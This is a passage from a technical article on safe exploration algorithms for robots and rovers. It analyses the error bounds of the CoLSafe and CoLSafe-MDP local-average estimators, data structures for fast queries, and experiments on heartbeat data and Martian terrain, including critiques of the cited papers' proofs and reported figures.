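where the number ξ sets how aggressively the gambler bets. By the sub-Gaussian condition with γ = ξwₜ/σ, the average of the first part is at most exp(ξ²wₜ²/2), and the second part cancels this. The expected factor is therefore at most 1. A process like this capital, whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, is called a supermartingale.

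The argument requires only that the weight wₜ is known before the noise ωₜ occurs. The learner may therefore use all earlier results to choose the candidate aₜ, because this choice fixes the weight before the noise occurs.

Let Wₙ be the sum of all wₜωₜ so far and Vₙ the sum of all wₜ². After n trials the capital is exp(ξWₙ/σ − ξ²Vₙ/2). It is large when the noise sum is large, but only if ξ has the right sign and size, which nobody knows beforehand. The proof therefore splits the initial capital over all values of ξ according to a standard normal distribution, a step known as the method of mixtures. The integral has a closed form:

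Mₙ = (1 + Vₙ)^(−1/2) · exp( Wₙ² / (2σ²(1 + Vₙ)) ).

The expected value of Mₙ is still at most 1. Since Mₙ cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance that it exceeds 1/δ to at most δ. Solving for Wₙ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Wₙ| ≤ σ √( 2 (1 + Vₙ) ln( √(1 + Vₙ) / δ ) ).

No weight exceeds 1, so Vₙ is at most κₙ(a). Dividing by κ and using 1 + κ < 2κ for κ above 1 gives a noise limit of

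2σ √( ln( √(1 + κ) / δ ) / κ ),

which shrinks roughly as 1/√κ.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies the same estimator to an agent that moves among a finite number of states, but keeps Vₙ instead of replacing it by κ. This makes a large difference for kernels that taper off. For ten trials of weight 0.2 each, κ is 2 and Vₙ is 0.4. With the numbers from the worked example below, the noise limit is 0.23 with κ and 0.13 with Vₙ. With a box kernel, Vₙ equals κ, and the gain for many trials is a factor of about √2.

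### From one trial and one candidate to the whole run

In 2023, Baumann and colleagues used Markov's inequality to prove a result for one candidate after one fixed number of trials, then applied it as if it held for all candidates after every trial, as the safety guarantee requires. Their proof also assumed independent, identically distributed noise, and in one step it treated all the earlier factors as known given only the current weight.

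The 2025 proof conditions on the whole past instead, and it extends the bound to all times with a stopping-time argument. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. A gambler in a fair or unfavourable game cannot gain on average by choosing when to leave, so the expected capital is at most 1 at any stopping time as well. Let τ be the first trial at which the noise sum exceeds its limit, or infinity if it never does. If τ is finite, the capital at τ exceeds 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability that the noise sum ever exceeds its limit is therefore at most δ, and the formula is unchanged.

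Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that their limit depends only on the data that carry weight, not on the total number of trials. In CoLSafe, a trial therefore changes neither the estimate nor the error bound at any candidate farther away than λ. The more obvious approach of dividing δ among the trials would make the result depend on their total number, and the learner would have to recompute every error bound after each trial.

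The extension from one candidate to all D of them does widen the bound. A union bound states that the chance of at least one failure among D events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The 2025 proof therefore allows each candidate a failure probability of δ/D. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had done the same with their options in 2011, so the paper that the 2023 proof built on already contained both missing steps. For a function with a single component, the error bound of Baumann and colleagues becomes

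βₙ(a) = Lλ + (2σ/κ) √( ln( √2 · D/δ ) ) if 0 < κ ≤ 1,

βₙ(a) = Lλ + 2σ √( ln( √(1 + κ) · D/δ ) / κ ) if κ > 1.

With L = 1, λ = 0.1, σ = 0.05, δ = 0.05, D = 1,000 and a box kernel of weight 1, the bound takes these values:

| Trials within λ (κ) | Bias limit | Noise limit | Error bound β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.320 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
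| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.104 |

Increasing the data from 100 trials to 10,000 reduces the error bound by less than a quarter, and the bound never falls below 0.1, however much data is added.

The 2023 formula lacks the factor D and gives bounds of 0.283 for a single trial and 0.165 for ten. These narrower bounds have no valid guarantee for the whole candidate set. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 5 percent chance of failure, the proof allows 50 wrong intervals on average. Because D appears only inside the logarithm, including it widens the bounds only a little, even on a large grid. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the noise limit for ten trials rises from 0.105 to 0.134.

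### Several constraint functions

The 2025 preprint applies a union bound over candidates but not over functions. Its error bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one function at a time, but its theorem is stated with that same probability for the reward and all q constraints together. If the bounds for the reward and four constraints can each fail with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 0.25.

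Baumann and colleagues published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in November 2025. Murali and colleagues, who cite that version, treat its bound as one for a single state and a single function. They then add a union over both. They have one reward and one constraint, so each pair of a state and a function gets a failure probability of δ/(2D). In general, an engineer who wants the full theorem for q constraints and one reward should replace δ/D by

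δ / ((q + 1) · D).

For the safety claim alone, δ/(qD) is enough, because its proof doesn't use the reward. The correction increases the error bound only slightly. In the example with ten nearby trials, the bound rises from 0.205 to 0.209 with two functions and to 0.216 with ten.

In the 2025 version, a constraint function may also be a vector with several components, and the constraint requires the vector's length to stay at or above the threshold. For instance, the vector could point from the centre of a forbidden region to the robot's hand, so that a minimum length keeps the hand out. The lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference, so a bound on the error in the vector also bounds the error in its length. With m components, the factor √(1 + κ) in the logarithm becomes (1 + κ)^(m/2). For three components and ten nearby trials, the bound is 0.216.

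### The theorem and the proof of safety

The engineer supplies a safe seed, the constant L, the noise level σ and a target accuracy β̄, which has to be larger than Lλ. CoLSafe chooses its trials as SafeOpt does. It stops when the safe set did not grow in the last round and no interval at the potential maximizers and expanders is wider than 2β̄. It then returns the safe candidate with the highest lower bound on the reward. Baumann and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

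1. every candidate tried satisfies every constraint, and
2. the algorithm stops after finitely many trials and returns a candidate whose reward is at most 2β̄ below the best reward in the reachable set.

With several functions, this probability holds once δ is divided as described above.

The proof of safety is the same induction as for SafeOpt, with the new error bound in place of the GP's. Each new candidate a is added to the safe set on the basis of an already certified neighbour z. The event that all the error bounds hold covers the whole run, so the induction counts the failure probability δ only once.

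The proof uses the constant L twice, to bound the bias of the estimate at z and to bound how far g can fall between z and a. Both bounds may be false if the engineer sets L too low, and both are looser than necessary if L is too high.

The fixed bias term can also stop exploration at the start. Suppose the seed is a single candidate that lies 0.08 above the threshold, with L = 1 and λ = 0.1. Every trial takes place at the seed, so the estimate there approaches the true value, but the lower bound computed from the data stays at least 0.02 below the threshold. The algorithm therefore remains safe but never certifies a neighbour. The finer bias limit based on average distance would avoid this deadlock, as would a smaller bandwidth.

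### How many trials it takes

The proof that CoLSafe stops rests on a number N, the number of nearby trials after which the error bound is guaranteed to be at most β̄. In the example with a box kernel, N is 48 for β̄ = 0.15 and 1,351 for β̄ = 0.11. It increases without limit as β̄ approaches Lλ, because the noise limit has to fit into the gap between them. (The preprint's formula for N covers functions with one component, and more components require a somewhat larger number.)

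Baumann and colleagues show that the algorithm stops at most N · D trials after the safe set last grew. They prove that this last growth happens at some finite time but do not say when. Murali and colleagues use a counting argument that also gives CoLSafe an explicit limit on the total number of trials. After N trials at a candidate, its interval is at most 2β̄ wide and can never widen again. The algorithm can therefore choose an interval wider than 2β̄ at most N times per candidate, or N · D times in all. In any other round, all the intervals are narrow enough, so the algorithm either stops or has just enlarged the safe set. The safe set can grow at most D times, so the total is at most (N + 1) · D trials.

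For β̄ = 0.15 and 1,000 candidates, this is 49,000 trials, or about 17 days if each takes 30 seconds. For β̄ = 0.11, it is 1.35 million trials, or more than 15 months. These worst-case figures assume each candidate needs its own N trials. Murali and colleagues note that a trial also reduces the uncertainty at neighbouring candidates, so actual runs are shorter.

### Why the result is only near-optimal

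Let a* be the candidate with the highest reward in the final safe set, and let â be the one that CoLSafe returns. The upper bound at a* is at least its true reward, which no other candidate's lower bound can exceed. So a* is still among the potential maximizers when the algorithm stops, and its interval is at most 2β̄ wide. Writing l and u for the lower and upper bounds on the reward,

f(â) ≥ l(â) ≥ l(a*) ≥ u(a*) − 2β̄ ≥ f(a*) − 2β̄.

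The second step holds because â has the highest lower bound of all safe candidates. If two candidates' rewards differ by less than the width of the intervals, the intervals are too wide to separate them, and the algorithm may return the worse one. The last step is to show that the final safe set contains the whole reachable set. If a reachable candidate were still missing, some neighbour would be a potential expander with an interval at most 2β̄ wide, and that neighbour's lower bound would already have been high enough to admit the missing candidate.

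Since β̄ must exceed Lλ, the guaranteed gap in reward is always larger than 2Lλ, which is 0.2 in the example. Baumann and colleagues used L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5 in their robot experiments, so the guaranteed gap there is larger than 2 × 1.75 × 0.5 = 1.75.

The accuracy also determines which candidates count as reachable, because 2β̄ replaces the small error ε in the definition of the reachable set. With β̄ = 0.15, L = 1 and a grid spacing of 0.05, the next grid point counts as reachable only if its neighbour's value is at least 0.35 above the threshold. A large β̄ therefore weakens the guarantee both by allowing a larger gap to the best reward and by defining that best reward over a smaller set. CoLSafe may well certify candidates outside this set, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

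### Choosing the bandwidth

Baumann and colleagues remark that the user can reach any desired precision by choosing β̄ and λ, given enough trials. A smaller bandwidth λ lowers the floor Lλ but leaves fewer trials inside the window. If the trials are spread evenly in three dimensions, halving λ reduces their number to an eighth. With 80 trials within 0.1 of a candidate, the error bound there is 0.139. Halving λ leaves ten of them and raises the bound to 0.155. With 800 trials, halving λ instead lowers the bound from 0.113 to 0.085.

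If λ is smaller than the grid spacing, each candidate's window contains only that candidate. The estimate is then the average of that candidate's trials, and data about one candidate help certify another only through the Lipschitz step.

The proof requires a fixed bandwidth λ, so it does not cover a window that starts wide and shrinks as data accumulate. Changing λ in response to the results would change the weights of old trials after their noise is known, and the proof needs those weights to be set beforehand. The engineer can instead choose several bandwidths before the run, compute an error bound for each and use the tightest bound at each candidate. The guarantee then holds if they divide δ by the number of bandwidths. Baumann and colleagues leave an adaptive bandwidth to future work, as do Murali and colleagues, who also suggest local Lipschitz constants. These would reduce the bias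 term wherever the function is less steep than at its steepest point.

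## Data structures that avoid reading every data point

A direct implementation of CoLSafe's local average reads every earlier trial at each query. Baumann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that preprocessing reduces the work per query to order (log n)^d, a figure from Rao and Protopopescu's *On PAC learning of functions with smoothness properties using feedforward sigmoidal networks* (1996). The 2025 paper by Baumann and colleagues gives order log n instead. Murali and colleagues note in their paper on finite state spaces that the 2025 implementation scaled linearly, so the experiments did not use this saving.

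### Range trees with stored sums

A range tree finds the sum of all measurements in an interval without adding them one by one. In one dimension, the program sorts the trials by position, groups them into pairs, then into pairs of pairs, and so on until one group contains every trial. For each group, it stores the number of trials and the sum of their measured values. If there are eight trials, numbered by position, and the interval contains trials 2 to 7, the program adds the totals for trial 2, the pair 3 and 4, the pair 5 and 6, and trial 7. It therefore reads four totals instead of six measurements. With a million trials, it reads at most about 40 totals, however many trials the interval contains.

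With two coordinates, each group of points along the first coordinate has its own tree, sorted by the second. A query finds order log n groups and searches each group's tree, which takes order (log n)² steps in total. Each further coordinate adds another layer of trees and another factor of log n. For n points with d coordinates, Rao and Protopopescu give order n(log n)^(d−1) for both preprocessing time and storage.

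They wanted an estimator that takes less computation than training a neural network. They divide the space into small cubes before seeing any data, and estimate the function at a point by averaging the measurements in the cube containing it. The range tree stores the count and sum for each occupied cube, and their theorem gives the time needed to retrieve them. The theorem therefore covers only weights that are constant on fixed cells. Because CoLSafe's window is a ball centred on the candidate, its set of points differs for each candidate, and the theorem does not give the (log n)^d cost for CoLSafe's estimator.

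A range tree can handle a moving window if the window is a box. The engineer can use the largest cube that fits inside the ball of radius λ and give every trial in it weight 1. All these trials lie within λ of the candidate, so the bias limit Lλ still holds, and so does the rest of the safety proof. The cube leaves out many usable trials, because it fills only 37 percent of the ball in three dimensions and 6 percent in six. The weights can also decrease with distance, provided they are a polynomial in the coordinates. For the Epanechnikov kernel, whose weight is 1 minus the squared distance divided by λ², the tree must store a few more sums, such as those of the coordinates and their squares.

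Rao and Protopopescu analyse a fixed dataset and don't give the time needed to add a point. A standard method for adding points keeps several trees whose sizes are different powers of two. A new point forms a tree of size one, and whenever two trees have the same size, the program merges them into a new tree. Each point goes through at most log₂ n rebuilds, so the amortised time per insertion is of order (log n)^d. A single insertion can still require rebuilding a tree from all the data. Each query also has to search every tree, which can multiply the query time by up to a factor of order log n. A safe learner can avoid the rebuilds because all its trials lie on the candidate grid. The program can lay out the tree over the grid before the first trial and afterwards update only the stored totals.

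### Where (log n)^d is larger than n

For any fixed dimension, (log n)^d eventually grows more slowly than n, but the data may have to become very large first.

| Dimension d | (log₂ n)^d for a million points | Number of points above which (log₂ n)^d stays below n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 397 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,900 | 980 |
| 4 | 158,000 | 66,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 million | 5.7 million |
| 6 | 63 million | 620 million |

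With a million points, the formula gives more steps than reading the whole list once there are five or more dimensions. For 400 trials of a robot arm with three tuned parameters, it gives 646 steps, so reading all the data is at least as good. These figures leave out constant factors. A refinement called fractional cascading removes one factor of log n from the search of a fixed dataset, which moves the crossover for a million points from five dimensions to six.

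### k-d trees and the number of neighbours

A k-d tree uses a single tree for all coordinates. It splits the data at the median of the first coordinate, splits each half at the median of the second, and continues through the coordinates in turn until only a few points remain in each box. To find the k nearest neighbours of a candidate, the program goes down to the box that contains it and collects the points there. It then works back up and skips every box that lies farther away than the k-th nearest point found so far.

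The tree only finds the neighbours. The program then computes each weight from the actual distance, so it can use any kernel. Building the tree takes order n log n steps, and a query takes order k + log n steps on average when the data are reasonably spread out and have few dimensions. In many dimensions, most boxes are closer to the candidate than its k-th neighbour is, so the program can skip few of them.

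CoLSafe needs all the trials within λ rather than a fixed number of neighbours. A k-d tree can list these too, which gives exactly the same result as the full average. But if the data are spread evenly, the list grows in proportion to n. In a unit cube with λ = 0.1, a ball in the interior contains 0.42 percent of the volume, so it holds about 42 neighbours among 10,000 points and 4,200 among a million. The tree removes more than 99 percent of the distance calculations, but query time still grows linearly with n. It removes far fewer when the window is wide. Baumann and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in their robot experiments, and a ball of that radius fills 30 percent of a cube with sides of 1.2, the range of each of their three stiffness settings.

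A k-d tree can also store the count and sum of the data in each box. The program can then add the totals of any box that lies completely inside the window and open only the boxes that the window's edge cuts through. For evenly spread data, the number of boxes cut by the edge grows as n^(1−1/d), so the number of steps grows sublinearly even for a round window, as long as the weights inside it are constant or polynomial. A hundred times more data takes about 22 times as many steps in three dimensions and about 46 times as many in six.

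Adding a point to a balanced k-d tree takes order log n steps, but a safe learner can unbalance the tree because it collects data outward from the seed. New points keep landing at the edge, and the branches there grow long. Merging trees of equal size, as with range trees, keeps the amortised insertion time at order (log n)².

### Hash tables of fixed cells

For fixed cells, the program can use a hash table instead of a range tree. It computes the index of a candidate's cell from the candidate's coordinates, then looks up the cell's count and sum in the table, which stores each entry at a location calculated from its index. Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026) make the same point about Rao and Protopopescu's method in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, and give order log n for a lookup. But with a good hash function, the expected time for a lookup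 or an insertion doesn't grow with n.

If the program halves each of the d coordinates m times, it creates 2^(md) cells, or 16.8 million for m = 4 and d = 6. The table only has to store occupied cells, but a candidate in an empty cell has no estimate.

According to Murali and colleagues, the error bound cannot be computed efficiently for this version. This is true for a window centred on the candidate, because the bound depends on κ, the total weight around the candidate, and κ depends on distances that a table of cell totals does not contain. But the average over a cell is also a local average, with weight 1 inside the cell and 0 outside, and the CoLSafe proof works for it too. κ is then the number of trials in the cell, which the table already stores, and the cell's longest diagonal replaces λ in the bias limit.

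This bound takes almost no computation but uses far less data. In three dimensions, a cube with a diagonal of 0.1 has about 1/22 of the volume of a ball with radius 0.1. If the data are evenly spread, each estimate therefore uses about 1/22 as many trials for the same bias limit, which makes the noise limit nearly five times as large.

### A test on heartbeats

Murali and colleagues tested the k-d tree on classifying heartbeats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database, which contains about 110,000 annotated beats from 48 half-hour recordings. Each heartbeat is a list of 100 numbers and belongs to one of five classes. To classify a new heartbeat, the program computes, for each class, the weighted share of nearby training heartbeats that belong to it. They compared the full average, a version that uses only the k nearest neighbours from a k-d tree, and an earlier classifier that must invert a matrix.

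| Training heartbeats | k-d tree: accuracy, query time | Full average: accuracy, query time | Matrix method: accuracy, query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.0%, 0.085 s | 86.4%, 0.140 s | 92.0%, 8.9 s |
| 10,000 | 96.4%, 0.395 s | 93.4%, 1.57 s | 92.0%, 8,619 s |
| 60,000 | 97.6%, 1.73 s | 95.6%, 11.6 s | not run |
| 87,554 | 97.8%, 1.69 s | 96.2%, 16.9 s | not run |

On the full training set, the k-d tree version was ten times faster than the full average and also more accurate. Building the tree took another 0.32 seconds. That delay would hardly matter if the tree were rebuilt after every robot trial, but it is too long for rebuilding the tree 100 times a second.

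The measured query times do not follow k + log n closely. From 1,000 to 60,000 heartbeats, log₂ n increases by a factor of 1.6, but the query time increases by a factor of 20. This is still much less than the 60-fold increase in data, and the time did not increase from 60,000 to 87,554 heartbeats. The fast growth at the start is likely due to the data having 100 dimensions, because a k-d tree can skip few boxes in that many dimensions. A larger k for the larger datasets would have the same effect, but the paper does not report k for these runs.

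The matrix method's time grew almost exactly with the cube of n. Its 8,619 seconds could probably have been cut greatly by factorising the matrix once and reusing the result, since one factorisation for 10,000 points takes about 33 seconds at ten billion operations a second.

### What the classifier's error bound assumes

The classifier also gives an error bound for each class probability, though this bound is a weaker guarantee than it appears. When Murali and colleagues ranked the predictions by uncertainty, the most uncertain tenth contained about 40 percent of the mistakes, so a doctor could use such a ranking to decide which heartbeats to check by hand.

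The proof treats the difference between a label and its probability as noise and sets the noise level σ to at most 1/4. But a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 1/2, and σ cannot be smaller than that, so the bound on the noise should be twice as large. The label's variance is 1/4, which may explain the error. Murali and colleagues also estimate the Lipschitz constant L with a formula that gives a lower bound, whereas the bound on the bias requires an upper bound on L. They describe this method as heuristic.

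For safe exploration, the more important assumption is that the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. That may be reasonable for randomly selected heartbeats, but a safe learner chooses each trial based on earlier results. With the full average, this problem is easy to fix because the 2025 CoLSafe proof covers trials chosen this way. The engineer can use the proof's error bound and keep the classifier's data structure, as long as the program counts every trial in the window.

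### How later trials change the weights

A separate problem with the k-d tree version is that it keeps only the k nearest points, whereas the CoLSafe proof requires each trial's weight to be fixed before its noise occurs. A trial loses its weight when enough later trials land closer to the candidate. The learner chooses those later trials after seeing the earlier result, so the noise in a measurement can influence whether that measurement still counts.

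When samples are independent, the positions of later points do not depend on the noise in earlier ones, so choosing neighbours by position alone does not bias the noise. The classifier can therefore use nearest neighbours without this bias, but a safe learner cannot.

Suppose k = 1 and the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The learner tries a setting near candidate a. If the noise is +σ, it moves on. If the noise is −σ, it runs a second trial closer to a, which replaces the first. The remaining error is +σ half the time and otherwise a fresh error with mean zero, so the expected error is σ/2. The proof relies on a noise sum with mean zero, but dropping the low result from the sum makes its mean positive. If the learner may replace the trial up to four times, the final error is +σ with probability 31/32.

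CoLSafe's selection rule is not designed to replace low results, but it depends on earlier measurements, so the proof cannot rule out a bias of this kind. The bias is dangerous if it leads to an overestimate of the constraint value, because the learner may then certify an unsafe candidate.

One way to restore the guarantee is to widen the error bound until it holds for every possible selection of k trials. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 trials out of 400, and the allowed failure probability has to cover all of them. With σ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidates, the noise limit for ten trials of weight 1 rises from 0.105 to 0.236. Increasing k lowers this limit only slowly, because the number of possible selections also grows.

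### Keeping the first k trials instead

The program can avoid the problem without widening the bound if, for each candidate, it keeps the first k trials that fall within λ and ignores all later ones. Trial t has its usual weight if fewer than k earlier trials lie within λ of the candidate, and zero weight otherwise. Neither the classifier study nor the CoLSafe papers propose this rule, and the argument for it here is an untested deduction from the 2025 proof.

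This weight depends only on the positions of trials 1 to t, which are all known before the noise in trial t occurs. Every trial that counts lies within λ, so the bias limit still holds. The CoLSafe error bound therefore applies to all candidates at all times, with κ now the total weight of the trials the program kept.

The optimality guarantee also holds if k is large enough. CoLSafe's proof relies on the error bound falling to the target accuracy β̄ after N nearby trials, so k = N is sufficient. In the earlier example, that means keeping 48 trials per candidate for β̄ = 0.15. With k = 10, the error bound would stay at 0.205 for the rest of the run.

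The rule freezes each estimate after k trials. At the edge of the safe set, where the first trials all come from the inner side, the estimate may therefore stay too optimistic even after the learner has tried the candidate itself many times. The bias limit Lλ covers this error, so safety is unaffected, but later trials would not tighten a finer limit based on the average distance.

The repair is valid, but it saves little computation on a finite candidate set. The program has to keep a record for each candidate and update the records near every new trial. If the records are running totals, the program can include every trial in them for about the same work and get a narrower error bound. A limit of k would be more useful if the program did not know the candidates in advance, but the CoLSafe proof requires a finite candidate set from the start.

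## Constant-time updates on a finite set of states

A learner that needs estimates only at a fixed list of candidates can keep running totals for each one instead of rereading old measurements. In a September 2026 preprint, Murali and colleagues use this approach in CoLSafe-MDP, a version of CoLSafe for an agent that has to travel between states, such as a Mars rover. Each update takes the same number of operations after a million measurements as after ten.

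### States, actions and ways back

A robot arm can try any certified setting next, whatever it tried before. A rover can only drive to a neighbouring patch of ground. The usual model for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which consists of

- a finite set of D states, for example the cells of a map,
- a finite set of actions, for example stay, up, right, down and left,
- a transition rule that gives the next state for each state and action,
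- a reward r(s) and a constraint function g(s), both unknown at the start, and
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy assigns an action to each state. The learner looks for the policy with the largest discounted sum r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …, and every state it visits must satisfy g(s) ≥ c. CoLSafe-MDP assumes the transition rule is known and deterministic. If a wheel slips and the rover ends up in an uncertified cell, the guarantee does not apply.

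*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses safe states that an agent cannot leave, such as a crater that a rover can enter but not exit. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, requires a new state to be reachable and returnable as well as safe. A state is reachable if some action leads to it from a certified state, and returnable if a path through safe states leads from it back to the certified set. In a simulation on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Without the returnability condition, the rover soon got stuck.

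Returnability matters in that test because safety depends on the direction of travel. The rover may be able to drive down a slope but not back up it. In the CoLSafe-MDP experiments, safety depends only on the cell and the rover can reverse every move, so any safe cell next to the certified set has a safe way back, and the returnability check never excludes anything.

### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

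CoLSafe-MDP keeps most of the structure of SNO-MDP, a GP-based algorithm from Wachi and Sui's *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Both maintain two sets of states. One is the pessimistic safe set, which contains the certified states, the only ones the rover may enter. A state joins this set if it passes SafeOpt's Lipschitz test and the rover can reach it from the set in one move and return. The set can therefore grow by only one layer of cells per round, even where a single measurement would rule out danger much farther away.

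The optimistic safe set follows the same rules with upper bounds instead of lower bounds, so it contains states that may still be safe. Murali and colleagues describe the states that fail its Lipschitz test as unsafe with high probability. This claim is too strong, because a safe state can fail if its neighbours lie too close to the threshold for the test to certify it.

CoLSafe-MDP runs in two phases. In the exploration phase, it looks for certified states from which one action leads to an uncertified state in the optimistic set. Of these certified states, it picks the one whose constraint value is most uncertain, goes there by the shortest certified path and takes measurements. If there are none, it goes to the most uncertain certified state. The phase ends when every interval for the constraint in the certified set is at most 2β̄ wide, where β̄ is the target accuracy. In the exploitation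 phase, the learner plans with the upper bounds on the reward and stays inside the certified set. It keeps measuring the reward as it moves, which corrects bounds that were too optimistic.

SNO-MDP can stop exploring earlier. Its stopping rule, ES², assigns the lowest plausible reward to every certified state and the highest plausible reward to every state that is only optimistically safe. If the best policy under these rewards stays inside the certified set, a larger set would not help, so exploration ends.

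### One update on a small grid

For each state s, the program stores three running totals: the weighted sum of the measured values, Y(s), the sum of the weights, κ(s), and the sum of the squared weights, V(s). Y has one entry for the reward and one for the constraint, so each state takes four numbers. When the rover measures a value y at state s′, the program computes the weight w = K_λ(s, s′) for every state s within λ of s′ and sets

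Y(s) ← Y(s) + w · y,

κ(s) ← κ(s) + w,

V(s) ← V(s) + w².

All other states keep their totals. The estimate at s is Y(s)/κ(s), and the error bound needs only κ and V:

β(s) = Lλ + (σ/κ) √( 2 (1 + V) ln( (2D/δ) √(1 + V) ) ).

This is the earlier bound for local averages, with the failure probability split over D states and two functions. It remains valid for a moving rover because the rover's position determines each weight before the noise occurs.

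For example, on a 5 × 5 grid with cells one unit apart and λ = 1, a measurement has weight 1 in its own cell and 1/2 in the four cells next to it. The rover has measured a constraint value of 0.30 above the threshold in the cell to the right of the centre, and now measures 0.24 in the centre.

| Cell | Y, κ, V before | Weight | Y, κ, V after | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.15, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0.39, 1.5, 1.25 | 0.26 |
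| Right of centre | 0.30, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.42, 1.5, 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Left, above and below (each) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.12, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The other 20 cells | no change | 0 | no change | no change |

With L = 0.08, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the error bound in the centre falls from 0.415 to 0.233. The lower bound there is now 0.027 above the threshold, but certifying a cell one unit away requires a margin of 0.08. If the rover measures twice more in the centre and the estimate stays at 0.26, the lower bound rises to 0.088, and the neighbouring cells can join the safe set.

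The running totals give exactly the same estimates as an average over all the data, so the safety proof still applies. The program can delete the raw measurements, but it then cannot change λ or the kernel, because it cannot recover the measurements from the totals.

The recursion requires only a finite list of candidates, although Murali and colleagues present it as a feature of their problem setting. Baumann and colleagues also assume such a list in CoLSafe, so the same totals would work for tuning a robot arm.

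### What the constant depends on

The time per update does not depend on n, but it grows with the number of states inside the radius λ, which increases exponentially with the dimension d. If λ is two grid spacings, the window contains 13 states in two dimensions, 33 in three and 485 in six. At five grid spacings, these counts rise to 81, 515 and about 80,000. With the wide window from the robot arm experiments and a grid of 8,000 candidates, one measurement would change the totals of up to about 2,400 candidates.

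The learner must also recompute the safe sets. The Lipschitz test can take up to D²/4 comparisons, as can SafeOpt's search for expanders. For the returnability condition, Turchetta and colleagues prove that the set of states with a way back stops changing after at most D repetitions of the one-step rule. A backward search from the certified states finds this set faster because it visits each state only once.

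Planning takes more work. Value iteration, a standard method, repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the reward and value of the best next state. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by γ. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 690 passes to reduce the error to a thousandth. For 1,600 states and five actions, that is about 5.5 million steps, whereas updating the totals of 13 states takes about 90 operations. Neither number grows with n, but a faster estimator saves little time because most of the phase is spent planning.

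### What the theorems guarantee

Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state. The proof is the same induction as for SafeOpt, since the rover only drives through certified states.

They also limit the length of the exploration phase. By the earlier counting argument, the learner picks at most N · D targets, and reaching each one takes at most as many moves as the longest of the shortest paths between certified states. With the constants from the example, a box kernel and β̄ = 0.10, the number N of nearby measurements needed is 97 on a 20 × 20 grid. If the longest of these paths is the 38 moves from corner to corner, exploration takes at most about 1.5 million moves.

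After exploration, the learned policy's value is at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) below the optimum. Since β̄ must exceed Lλ = 0.08, this bound is more than 16 when γ = 0.99. For comparison, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100.

Murali and colleagues' proof establishes near-optimality for CoLSafe-MDP only among policies that stay inside the final certified set. The proof uses a lemma on the reward from Wachi and Sui, which requires the certified set to eventually contain every state that a learner can safely certify to a given accuracy. Wachi and Sui prove this for SNO-MDP, but Murali and colleagues do not prove the corresponding result for CoLSafe-MDP. Their exploration phase can also end just after the safe set has grown, while there are still states left to certify. The safety theorem does not depend on the lemma.

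CoLSafe-MDP makes weaker assumptions than SNO-MDP. It requires the Lipschitz constant L, while SNO-MDP requires L and an RKHS norm bound for each function.

### The 20 × 20 grid

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, including the ES² stopping rule, on a 20 × 20 grid with randomly generated rewards and safety values. CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed nearly flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but less time to enlarge the safe set. Both methods reached a similar best reward, and neither entered an unsafe state.

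At this size, the growth in n explains only part of the difference, because a fresh factorisation for 300 data points takes 9 million operations, or about a millisecond at ten billion operations a second. The measured times therefore also depend heavily on how the programs were written, unless the rover collected far more data points than there were iterations.

### The Mars terrain

The other experiment used a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, with randomly generated rewards. Cells with slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe, and these made up one sixth of the grid.

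| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Exploitation time | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward, exploitation phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

CoLSafe-MDP was almost 14 times faster during exploration but only 2.4 times faster over both phases. This fits the earlier count, in which planning takes far more work than updating the totals.

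The reported number of certified states cannot be right. A 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and if one sixth of them are unsafe, about 1,333 are safe. Murali and colleagues conclude that CoLSafe-MDP certifies nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP. Even if it certified every safe cell, the ratio would be about two, assuming SNO-MDP's 674 is correct. Until they correct or explain the figure, the experiment does not establish how much larger CoLSafe-MDP's certified set was. A smaller set for SNO-MDP would be unsurprising, because ES² stops exploring once a larger set is no longer expected to increase reward.

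SNO-MDP's single violation is also weak evidence. Murali and colleagues ran it with a constant multiplier of about two standard deviations, but its safety theorem requires a larger one that grows. They also report having to change its published settings to reproduce its results. In Wachi and Sui's test, on a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain with a limit of 25 degrees, SNO-MDP took no unsafe actions, even with narrower intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations.

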